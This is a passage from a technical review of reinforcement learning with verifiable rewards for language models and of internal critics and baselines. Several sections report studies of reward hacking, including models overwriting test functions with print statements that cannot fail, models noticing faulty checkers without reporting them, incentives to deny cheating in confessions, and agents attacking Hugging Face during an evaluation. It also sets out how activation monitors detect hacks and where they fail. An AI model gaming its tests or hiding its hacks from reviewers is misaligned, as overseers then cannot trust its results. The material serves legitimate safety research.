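Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, no analysis of a training run, however careful, can be guaranteed to expose the hacks. Any run could have occurred in a world where every accepted response is correct or in one where some are hacks. The prompts, responses and scores are the same in both worlds, so the updates are too. An alarm based on the record of the run must therefore go off equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct responses.

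The record in this proof includes the policy's parameters and anything derived from them, such as its activations. Probes can still be useful, because the proof allows any accepted response to count as right or wrong while holding the starting model fixed. A real model has learned a great deal about programming before RLVR begins, so its activations may well differ between a working program and one that overwrites the tests. But the verifier's scores are not enough to tell which difference matters. That requires outside information, such as results from tests hidden from the policy or a reviewer's judgement, and the probe depends on the quality of that information.

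A modest amount of outside information can help a lot. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked whether a random quarter of accepted responses were actually correct, and used the hacks they found to correct each update. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted response. Their checks were always right, whereas a human reviewer would sometimes be wrong.

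### Telling a hacked pass from an honest one

A probe that can distinguish hacked passes from honest ones does more than predict the verifier's score. Every passing response scores 1, so even a perfect predictor of the score has an AUC of 0.5 on this task.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for signs of reward hacking in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. For each model, they trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking in everyday tasks. They passed the hidden states from the last four layers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. A linear classifier then estimated for each token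 which adapter had produced it, and the monitor averaged these estimates over the response.

The researchers tested the monitor on new adapters trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's verdict on each response as the correct label. The monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across the mixtures. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

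The result is weaker evidence about hacking than it looks. The classifier was trained on labels for which adapter wrote each response, not whether the response was a hack, so it could have learned any difference in style between the two sets of training examples. F1 also depends heavily on how common hacks are. If 80% of responses are hacks, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89. The experiment also did not compare hacked and honest responses that had both passed a test.

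Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, come much closer to that comparison. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, with up to three rounds of code and feedback in each. In one setting the model could edit the visible tests, and in the other it could only read them. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the attempts as containing a shortcut or not, based on the final files and the results, including those of a hidden test suite. A fixed rule labelled the other 36,661 as free of shortcuts, because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. Another model's labels matched 95.9% of an earlier set of these labels. In an audit of 305 attempts, a human annotator, who had a language model's help reading the code, agreed with 97.0% of the labels.

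The activation monitor scores every token from the hidden states of two layers and averages the eight highest scores. Its AUC was 0.987. This measure compared only attempts at the same problem, so the monitor could not raise its AUC by recognising problems that invite cheating. Among read-only attempts that passed the visible tests, the AUC was 0.993. For this model and these shortcuts, the activations separate hacked from honest passes almost perfectly.

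However, most of this information is also visible in the code. A simple classifier that used 22 features of the final files, such as whether the code contained literal values from the tests, had an AUC of 0.985. Activations had a clearer advantage when the tests were read-only, with an AUC of 0.997 against 0.973. They also allow a monitor to act before the model finishes writing. Adding the file features to several activation monitors raised the overall AUC to 0.997.

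The choice of label mattered more than the choice of monitor. Jiang and colleagues compared two labels: whether the model attempted a shortcut, and whether the shortcut succeeded, meaning the code passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The results below come from the setting with editable tests.

| Monitor | Trained and tested on attempts | Trained and tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts |
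|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, linear readouts | 0.962 | 0.987 | 0.303 |
| Activations, eight highest tokens | 0.981 | 0.968 | 0.650 |
| Features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.833 | 0.246 |

An AUC of 0.303 means that the monitor usually ranked an honest attempt as more suspicious than a shortcut. This is likely because only 333 attempts in the test data were successful exploits, while 2,478 contained a shortcut. Training on successes labels the failed shortcuts as negatives, so a monitor can learn to treat an emptied test file as evidence of an honest attempt. A monitor trained this way is partly predicting the verifier's score again. The figures for successes are also less certain, because 80% of the successful exploits came from three problems.

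Jiang and colleagues had to use prompts that permitted or encouraged shortcuts, since only 0.9% of attempts contained one under a neutral prompt with read-only tests. The monitors still worked on attempts collected without the permissive wording, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00. They were less accurate on new kinds of cheating, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82 for detecting test tampering when the training data contained none. In a different coding environment, the monitor that averages the eight highest token scores had an AUC of only 0.634.

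### The rebound in test rewriting

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied hacking that emerged during training without any prompt to cheat. Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that runs the tests. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test.

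Hacking developed in three phases. In the first ten steps or so, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones. They then went back to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, replacing them with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

The earlier formula for a hack's average advantage, (1 − h)(g − s), gives a simple account of this. At first a hack's pass rate, g, is below an honest attempt's, s, so training discourages hacking. Once the models find a rewrite that always passes, g is close to 1 and hacking takes over. Wu and Tang's experiments suggest that the honest pass rate matters too. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the rebound came sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly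 and never rebounded, although Llama did. Under the formula, a perfect hack still has an advantage over honest solving on easy problems, but training can only reinforce a hack that the policy tries.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had access to the test function, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. The same models trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

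To look for this in the activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In one pair, a support worker paid per closed ticket either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in hidden states between the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. A rollout's position along this direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed hacking much less closely.

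This is striking because the direction was derived without any examples of hacked code. But the other rollouts include failed solutions as well as honest passes, so 0.97 does not measure how well the direction separates hacked passes from honest ones. Successful hacks also cluster late in training, so a score that simply drifted upwards over time would look like a good detector. The score stayed flat in runs without access to the test function, which counts against drift as the explanation.

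### Whether the model can tell the difference

The monitors above detect a hack, but a model could produce one without representing it as a failure. To examine this, Beigi and colleagues showed every checkpoint of their model the same programs, including hacks, and asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and, if the two differed, why. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

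The researchers computed a separate direction for each of the three abilities from the model's hidden states just before it answered. On new examples, these directions predicted a high score with AUCs of 0.86 for assessing correctness, 0.90 for predicting acceptance and 0.85 for explaining the exploit. The labels came from the model's own answers, so the AUCs measure how well the activations predict those answers. They are weaker evidence that the activations track whether a program is correct.

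Those reports changed during training. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of the hacks as correct solutions and only 11% as wrong. By step 200, the figures were 14% and 74%. Sustained hacking began around step 164. A critic that relied on the model's assessment of its own work would therefore have been least useful early on, when training was first reinforcing hacks.

Removing the three directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, so they have some effect on behaviour, but it also increased ordinary failures. Training on the complete test suite reduced the hack rate from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, although the model could still recognise and explain about as many of the hacks as before. Restoring the flawed tests brought back sustained hacking in 22 steps.

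*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a model outputs and what its activations contain. A 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. It was rewarded for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, and under some settings it learned to give that answer almost every time. A linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still detect from the model's activations whether the conclusion followed. A critic trained to predict the verifier's score would have learned which answers were rewarded instead.

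### Confessions and the argument for separate rewards

If a model often knows that it has cheated, it may be possible to train it to say so. Ordinary RLVR does not reward it for doing so. Training its stated confidence against the verifier's score does not help either, because the confidence then predicts whether the output will pass, not whether the model solved the task. Under the calibration reward R − (q − R)² used by Damani and colleagues, where R is the verifier's score and q is the stated confidence, the best confidence to state after a hack that is certain to pass is 1.

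*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession's honesty independently of the answer's score. The confessions left out little of the misbehaviour. The argument for this design is that admitting to cheating doesn't lower the model's task reward.

That removes one reason to lie, but a confession also needs a judge, and the judge can be wrong. Suppose the policy has hacked, and the judge detects a false denial with probability d. If an accepted report earns 1 point, a denial earns 1 − d on average. A true confession earns a, the probability that the judge believes it. Honesty pays only if

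a > 1 − d

If the judge detects 30% of false denials and accepts 60% of true confessions, a model that hacked earns an average reward of 0.7 for denying it and 0.6 for confessing. Training then teaches the model to deny, even though the report has no effect on the task reward. It is hardest to make confession earn more than denial when the judge misses most hacks, which is also when a confession would be most valuable.

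Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments test an incentive with the same structure. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns b, because tests can never prove it. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails, which it manages with probability p. By their simplest prediction, honest reports of bugs survive when

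pr/b > 1

In seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with honesty collapsed. Honesty collapsed in most runs below it, although it recovered in some because the model became better at finding valid evidence.

The fuller analysis replaces 1 with 1 + κ, where κ is the pull from cases in which the unchecked answer is right. In the code task, learning to call correct programs correct also makes the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. Confessions should work the same way. When most rollouts are honest, "I did not cheat" is usually true, and rewarding it in those cases makes the model more likely to say it after a hack. But a model rewarded too heavily for confessing might admit to hacks it had not committed, just as the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct when the ratio pr/b was 3.

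Even with separate rewards, an update for the confession can change the answer, and vice versa, because both come from the same weights. *Split Personality Training* avoids part of this problem by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter cannot affect the answers. But training on the task can still change the activations that the reporter depends on, so the reporter can go out of date like any other internal critic.

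The argument for separate rewards therefore holds only if the judge is accurate enough on the hacks that the verifier misses and the model recognises what it did as a hack. These conditions are fairly demanding, and Beigi and colleagues' results at step 40 suggest that the model may not recognise its hacks.

### Reporting a broken test

A model can also report a fault in the verifier before exploiting it, which matters most when the task cannot be done honestly. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, concluded that the attack seemed motivated mainly by interest in how the scoring worked rather than in stealing answers. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks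 that were unintentionally impossible.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether models cheat less when they can report faulty checkers. Eight frontier models were given nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Every model attempted them under four conditions: with a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, with a written policy against hacking, with both, and with neither. The models received no additional training.

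| Condition | Episodes with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The models filed 154 reports, and 153 of them identified the actual defect. Only two reports came from episodes that also involved hacking. The fraction of problems solved did not change detectably.

The models often noticed a defect without mentioning it in their answer. Across all conditions, including one with only a brief instruction against hacking, they raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of episodes, but in the submitted answer in only 11.8%. When they had the reporting tool, they used it in only 16.4% of episodes, or 26.4% when they also had the policy. A missing report is therefore poor evidence that the tests are sound.

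The tool's own contribution is hard to isolate because the prompt that introduced it also told the models that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. A brief instruction against hacking, with no tool or policy document, reduced the rate to 16.9%, close to the 15.0% with the tool.

The experiment does not show how often models would report a defect that does not exist, for instance on a problem that is merely too hard for them, because every problem on which they could file a report had a defect. Gomez ran nine sound problems as a control, but only without the reporting tool. The rate of false reports would matter a great deal if training began to reward reporting.

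## The critic as a baseline

Setting the baseline is the safest of an internal critic's four jobs, because the critic's errors add noise without changing what the policy learns on average. This holds only if the baseline for a response does not depend on that response. That condition is limiting for internal critics, because the policy produces some of the most informative activations while writing the response.

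### Why errors do not change the direction

Fix a prompt x. Subtracting a baseline b(x) changes the update for response y by −b(x) ∇log π(y | x). Since π ∇log π = ∇π, the average of this change over all responses is zero:

E[b(x) ∇log π(y | x)] = b(x) Σ ∇π(y | x) = b(x) ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so subtracting the same b(x) from every response's reward doesn't change the expected gradient. The proof doesn't require b(x) to be accurate. It can even be random, as long as it is independent of y for a given prompt.

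Errors do add noise. For a verifier that gives 0 or 1, the average squared multiplier is

E[(R − b)²] = V(1 − V) + (b − V)²

No baseline that depends only on the prompt can remove the noise V(1 − V). The critic adds the square of its error to this noise, so small errors add little. On held-out mathematics problems, the average error of Choi and colleagues' probe was about 0.14. An error of that size raises the noise on a prompt with a 30% pass rate from 0.21 to 0.23. It matters more on a prompt with a 95% pass rate, where it raises the noise by 41%, from 0.048 to 0.067.

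The same proof works token by token. The baseline for a token can depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, because the probabilities of the next token also add up to 1. It cannot depend on that token or later ones. PPO's critic can therefore predict a new value at every position without biasing the update, as long as PPO subtracts these predictions from the actual final score. Many versions of PPO also replace part of the final score with later predictions. The critic's errors then bias the update, as Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*.

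### When the baseline depends on the response

Now suppose the baseline is b(x, y), a prediction that uses the response itself. The average update becomes

E[(R(x, y) − b(x, y)) ∇log π(y | x)] = ∇E[R(x, y) − b(x, y)]

where the gradient on the right treats b as a fixed function of the response. Training now maximises the score minus the prediction, which favours responses that pass when the critic expects them to fail.

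For example, suppose two responses to the second-largest-number task both pass, so the verifier gives them the same score. The critic predicts 0.9 for the response that uses a familiar method and 0.2 for the one that uses an unusual method. Their advantages are +0.1 and +0.8, so training reinforces the unusual solution eight times as strongly.

How much harm this does depends on what information the critic extracts from the response. Suppose the critic partly predicts the score, so that b = V + c(R − V) for some c between 0 and 1. The advantage is then (1 − c)(R − V), which has the right sign but is smaller. At c = 1 the baseline equals the score, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. A critic that predicts the score of each response perfectly is therefore useless as a baseline for those responses. GRPO has a mild version of this problem because a group's average score includes the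 response's own score. With sixteen rollouts, c is 1/16, so the advantage shrinks by about 6% before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The damage is worse when the prediction depends on something other than the score. If the critic has learned that long responses usually fail, it predicts lower scores for them, so long responses that pass get larger advantages and those that fail get smaller penalties. Training then pushes the policy toward longer responses, even if length has no effect on the score.

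In principle, adding the term ∇E[b(x, y)] back to the update removes the bias. Computing that term requires averaging the critic's prediction over every response the policy might give. This average is easy to compute for an agent with a few possible actions, but estimating it for a language model would take many extra rollouts. In the extreme case where b equals R, the correction also gains nothing, because it is ∇E[R], the gradient that training needs to estimate.

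Tucker and colleagues examined published methods that used such corrections for simulated robot control. In the code for one of them, Q-Prop, a normalisation step rescaled the main term but not the correction, so the bias remained. On two walking and running tasks, this version outperformed a standard algorithm, while a repaired version only matched the standard algorithm, so the bias was evidently helping. Another method with a biased update did best on one of these tasks but was unstable on the other, so bias does not reliably help. Tucker and colleagues also found that a more accurate ordinary value estimate would reduce noise much more than a baseline that depends on the action.

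### How POISE keeps the baseline independent

Choi and colleagues call their method Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation (POISE). It uses a response's activations only to set the baseline for a different response to the same prompt.

For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs. Of these, 2,560 are the layer-19 hidden state averaged over the last ten tokens of the prompt, and another 2,560 are the same average over the last ten tokens of the reasoning. The other three summarise the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible tokens.

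The target for each rollout leaves out that rollout's own score. With K rollouts on a prompt, the target for rollout i is the average score of the others:

V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ R(x, yⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

POISE samples only two rollouts per prompt during training, so the probe's target for each rollout is the other rollout's score. A single score of 0 or 1 is a noisy estimate of the pass rate, but it is correct on average, and fitting the probe by squared error across many examples averages out the noise.

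Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Sample two independent rollouts for each prompt and score both.
2. Collect the probe's inputs, φ₁ and φ₂, from the two rollouts.
3. Compute each baseline from the other rollout: b₁ = g(φ₂) and b₂ = g(φ₁), where g is the probe.
4. Update the policy with the advantages R₁ − b₁ and R₂ − b₂.
5. Refit the probe on the new rollouts and a buffer of 4,096 recent examples, then drop the oldest examples from the buffer.

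Suppose the first rollout passes and the second fails, and the probe predicts 0.40 from the first and 0.25 from the second. The first rollout then gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and the second gets 0 − 0.40 = −0.40.

The baselines have to be computed before the probe is refitted. One of the new training examples pairs φ₂ with R₁, the first rollout's score. If the probe were already fitted to that example, b₁ = g(φ₂) would contain information about R₁, and swapping the rollouts would no longer keep b₁ independent of R₁. A linear probe with 5,123 inputs can fit 4,096 examples almost exactly, so the leak could be large. Tucker and colleagues found this mistake in the code for one of the robot-control methods, and warn that a flexible enough baseline can shrink the learning signal to zero.

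A simpler option is to use the other rollout's score as the baseline, which requires no probe. This is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), and POISE uses it for the first 16 steps of its main experiments while the buffer fills. RLOO is also unbiased, but with two rollouts its average squared multiplier is 2V(1 − V), or 0.42 on the 30% prompt, compared with 0.21 for an exact value. The probe is less noisy than RLOO on this prompt as long as its typical error is below 0.46, which is a lenient standard. The probe would need a typical error of about 0.17 to match the average of seven other rollouts.

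### What the probe gains from the response

Choi and colleagues tested which inputs matter by training probes on one kind of input at a time and comparing the probes' predictions with pass rates measured over eight rollouts.

| Input | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hidden states | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Reasoning hidden states | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
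| Response length | 0.251 | 0.494 |

In a related test of probe designs on the same model, a linear probe that used all three kinds of internal input had an error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834. Larger, non-linear probes did not improve the correlation.

The reasoning predicts the pass rate much better than the prompt does, even though the pass rate is a property of the prompt, because an attempt reveals difficulties that are hard to anticipate. If the reasoning in one attempt ends in uncertainty, the policy will probably have difficulty with the next attempt at the same prompt.

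Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic, a full copy of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to predict pass rates on mathematics problems. The critic's correlation was 0.676, compared with 0.870 for the probe. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had the higher correlation in 18 and the lower error in 16. However, the critic saw only the prompt, while the probe also had a finished attempt. A probe given only the prompt had a correlation of 0.569, lower than the critic's. Both the critic and the probe were also trained on only 4,096 examples, which is few for a network with billions of parameters. The results show that POISE's inputs are informative and take little compute to obtain, but they are weak evidence that a policy's activations contain more information about a prompt's difficulty than a trained critic could learn from the prompt.

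### Why many prompts with few rollouts reduce noise

A baseline that takes little compute also changes how training can allocate its rollouts. Suppose each update uses B rollouts, with m for each of n prompts. Let Z be one rollout's contribution to the update, (R − b) ∇log π. Part of the variance in Z, Σ_w, comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest, Σ_b, comes from differences between prompts in their average contribution.

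Averaging m rollouts on the same prompt leaves a variance of Σ_w/m + Σ_b, since extra rollouts do nothing about the choice of prompt. Averaging over n = B/m independent prompts divides this by n:

Cov(update) = Σ_w/B + (m/B) Σ_b

The within-prompt term depends only on the total number of rollouts, B, but the between-prompt term grows in proportion to m, the number of rollouts per prompt. If Σ_b is a quarter of Σ_w, the variance is 3Σ_w/B with eight rollouts per prompt and 1.5Σ_w/B with two. Using two therefore halves the variance for the same total number of rollouts.

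The formula assumes that the baseline is equally good for every m. GRPO's baseline gets noisier as the group shrinks, so GRPO has to trade a better baseline against a wider range of prompts. A probe largely avoids that trade-off, but it can reduce only Σ_w, because an unbiased baseline does not change the average update for any prompt.

Choi and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. They used fixed pass rates supplied with the dataset as the baseline, so that only the division of rollouts among prompts differed. They estimated the variance from the optimiser's running averages, and at each of 20 training steps the estimate was higher with eight rollouts per prompt than with one. The gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains, as expected if such prompts push the parameters in more varied directions.

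According to the formula, one rollout per prompt is best. POISE uses two because it needs a second response to compute the baseline, so the information from that response has to make up for the loss of variety in prompts.

### Results in training

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table-reading tasks. The comparison methods included DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that discards prompts on which every rollout gets the same score, and PPO with a critic as large as the policy. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

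| Method | Rollouts per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

RLOO is the most informative comparison because it differs from POISE only in the baseline. The probe added 1.68 points for Qwen and 1.60 for OLMo. RLOO roughly matched DAPO even though its baseline is a single score, which suggests that its wider range of prompts made up for the noisier baseline. POISE's lead over PPO is smaller, at 0.86 and 0.59 points, and a different random seed could plausibly reverse it. Its clearer advantage over PPO is that it doesn't need a second large network.

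On mathematics alone, POISE mainly saved time. In Choi and colleagues' earlier experiments with Qwen3-4B, it scored 50.0% on seven sets of competition problems and took 36 hours, while DAPO scored 50.8% and took 49 hours. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, POISE scored 30.3% to DAPO's 29.6%, and took 18 hours to DAPO's 24.

A separate set of mathematics runs tested the independence condition directly.

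| Source of the baseline | Rollouts per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8% |
| Probe on the same response | 1 | 40.7% |
| Probe on the prompt only | 1 | 47.5% |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |

Setting each response's baseline from its own activations lowered the score by 9.4 points, nearly two-fifths of the improvement from training. The clearest comparison is with the prompt-only probe, which also used one rollout per prompt. That probe had much less information about the pass rate but scored 6.8 points higher, so the baseline's independence from the response mattered more than its accuracy.

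The experiment does not show which kind of damage was responsible. With one rollout per prompt, the same-response probe can presumably be fitted only to that response's own score. It would then learn to predict the response's correctness, which would shrink the advantages. The probe might also have pushed the policy toward responses with misleading activations. Smaller advantages mainly slow learning, so longer training could recover some of the lost progress, but updates in the wrong direction could make the policy worse over time. Tracking the average size of the advantages, and whether they correlate with features such as response length, would help to distinguish the two.

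### Where the guarantee is only approximate

The proof applies to the plain REINFORCE update, but POISE uses a PPO-style update, which can reuse a batch of rollouts several times. Later updates then rely on responses from a slightly outdated policy. To compensate, POISE weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. It also ignores a token once that ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, which is called clipping. The baseline's contributions cancel only when the average includes every response with the right weight. Clipping removes some of these contributions, and weighting individual tokens only partly corrects for the outdated samples, so an error in the baseline can affect the direction of the update. Neither problem arises on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, and the bias is probably small while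 the policy stays close to the one that produced the rollouts.

Dividing by length causes another departure. The objective that Choi and colleagues give averages over the tokens in each response, which divides the response's contribution by its length, |y|. The average contribution of the baseline is then

−b(x) E[(1/|y|) ∇log π(y | x)] = −b(x) ∇E[1/|y|]

This is not generally zero. A positive baseline pushes the policy toward longer responses, and overestimating the pass rate strengthens this effect. Other pressures can easily outweigh it. In the main Qwen3-4B run, the average length fell from about 6,500 to 4,500 tokens.

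The runs were also short. Choi and colleagues allowed two days on four GPUs for Qwen3-4B and six days for OLMo, and left much longer training to future work. Refitting kept the probe's error fairly steady during these runs, but small biases have more time to accumulate in a longer one.

### Deriving value from the policy's own probabilities

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, obtain a value estimate without fitting a probe. They compare the policy's token probabilities with those of a frozen reference model, π_ref. The theory resembles the maximum-entropy argument that Xu and colleagues used, except that the policy pays a penalty for departing from the reference model instead of earning a bonus for randomness. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and β the strength of the penalty. Before the last token, the optimal policy satisfies

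β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) − β KL(s) = V(next s) − V(s)

Here KL(s) is the average of the log-ratio over the tokens that the policy might choose. If training has raised a token's probability by more than this average, choosing that token should raise the value. At the last token, the verifier's score takes the place of the next value. Adding up the equation over a whole response cancels all the intermediate values:

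S = Σ [β log(π\* / π_ref) − β KL] = R − V(x)

The probabilities therefore determine how value changes during a response, but not its level. The maximum-entropy formula has the same gap. Kang and colleagues fill it with the average score of a group of eight rollouts, R̄. They then train the actual policy to satisfy the equation by minimising

½[S − (R − R̄)]²

Training treats the KL term as a constant. Otherwise the policy could reduce this loss by changing its probabilities for tokens it did not sample, without making successful responses more likely.

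Differentiating the loss shows that this is close to an ordinary baseline method. Gradient descent moves the policy along (R − R̄ − S) ∇log π(y | x), which is the usual update with a group-average baseline, except that S is also subtracted. S depends on the response, so it changes what training optimises, as intended here. For fresh rollouts, S on average penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model at each token.

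VIMPO also uses the internal critic in a second update, where it gives each token the advantage β log(π/π_ref) − β KL. This advantage does not include the verifier's score R, which enters training only through a separate loss. A token that training has already made unusually probable gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable still. This speeds up learning if the earlier changes were right, but it can also reinforce mistakes. In Kang and colleagues' ablation, including the token-level update made learning faster and moved the policy much further from the reference model, which fits this account.

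Other recent methods also work without a separate critic. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues) uses a model's logits as value estimates and can train with one rollout per prompt. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* learns values for intermediate steps.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with VIMPO and with GRPO. Over four benchmarks, VIMPO averaged 39.5% accuracy and GRPO averaged 37.4%. They ran each method with only one random seed and did not include a tuned version of PPO, so the two-point difference is fairly weak evidence. They also chose the two settings specific to VIMPO based on how training progressed, but did not tune the shared settings separately for each method.

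The gap was larger when 25% of the training scores were flipped at random. After 200 steps, VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%. Random flips halve the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses, but they do not favour any particular kind of wrong answer. The result is therefore evidence that VIMPO tolerates random noise, but not that it resists a verifier with a consistent flaw. Such a verifier would reinforce responses that exploit the flaw, and the token-level update could amplify this effect.

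## The critic in place of the final reward

Training with the critic as a baseline still requires a finished response with a real score. Producing one takes most of the computation on long tasks, since a proof can take 50,000 tokens and a software agent may work for dozens of turns before any test runs. The alternative, called bootstrapping, is to stop partway and update the policy on the critic's estimate of the partial response. This saves computation and can give credit to individual steps, so that a slip in the last line of a proof doesn't count against everything before it. However, the critic's errors then become part of the reward used to train the policy.

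### From the real score to the critic's estimate

Most methods control their reliance on the critic with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Let V̂(s_t) be the critic's prediction before step t, and r_t the reward at that step, which is zero until the last step brings the verifier's score R. The formula starts from the change in predicted value at each step:

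δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

The value after the last step counts as zero. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the current and later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

When λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V̂(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. When λ = 0, every step except the last gets V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t), which does not include the real score R.

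Suppose a response to the second-largest-number task has three steps: a plan, the main code and a finishing touch. The critic predicts 0.3 before the plan, 0.9 after it and 0.8 after the main code, and the response passes.

| Step | Change δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Main code | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
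| Finishing touch | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With λ = 0, training discourages the main code even though the response passed. That is correct if the code really did lower the chance of success, and training with λ = 1 would also discourage it on average over many rollouts. But if the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 is the critic's mistake, training with λ = 0 repeats it every time, while with λ = 1 it would only add noise. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more samples do not remove bias, and training can settle on a poor policy.

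In a long response, training relies heavily on the critic even when λ is close to 1. For a token 1,000 tokens before the end, λ = 0.99 gives the real score a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

### How errors change the direction of learning

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error, V̂ = V + e, and let a be the next piece of text after s. With λ = 0, the average update is

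E[(V̂(s·a) − V̂(s)) ∇log π(a | s)] = ∇E[V(s·a) + e(s·a)]

where s·a is the text so far followed by a, and the gradient on the right treats V and e as fixed functions. The term V̂(s) disappears because it is an ordinary baseline. Training therefore maximises the true value plus the critic's error, which favours responses that the critic overrates, the reverse of what a response-dependent baseline does.

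An error that is the same for every continuation does no harm. If the critic overrates all sixteen continuations of a prompt by 0.2, their average is also 0.2 too high, and subtracting that average leaves the advantages unchanged.

A critic's errors do not cancel out when they depend on a feature of the response. For example, a critic might add 0.1 to any partial proof containing the phrase "the remaining case is similar". If half the continuations in a group contain it, they each gain 0.05 relative to the group average and the others lose 0.05, regardless of merit. The same happens on every prompt, so a larger batch only makes training favor the phrase more consistently.

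Random errors also produce false winners. Suppose sixteen continuations have the same true value, and the critic scores each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. The largest of sixteen standard normal draws averages about 1.77, by the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), so the critic overrates the top continuation by about 0.18 on average. If the true values also vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score is on average 0.25 above the group's mean, and half of that lead is error.

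A critic computes its score from the text, so similar responses tend to get similar errors, and these can steer learning. Noise unrelated to the text would only slow learning, because the next group would have a different false winner. Selecting only the best-scoring continuation makes the problem worse, because zero-mean noise inflates the maximum of several value estimates but has little effect on their average, as *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) shows. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found clear overestimation when they trained a policy towards its critic's estimates in simulated robot control, and warned that the bias can build up over many updates.

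As a safeguard, POISE computes the baseline for each rollout from a different rollout. This doesn't help when the critic replaces the reward, because the critic then has to evaluate the response being rewarded.

### Ordinary critics often miss changes in value

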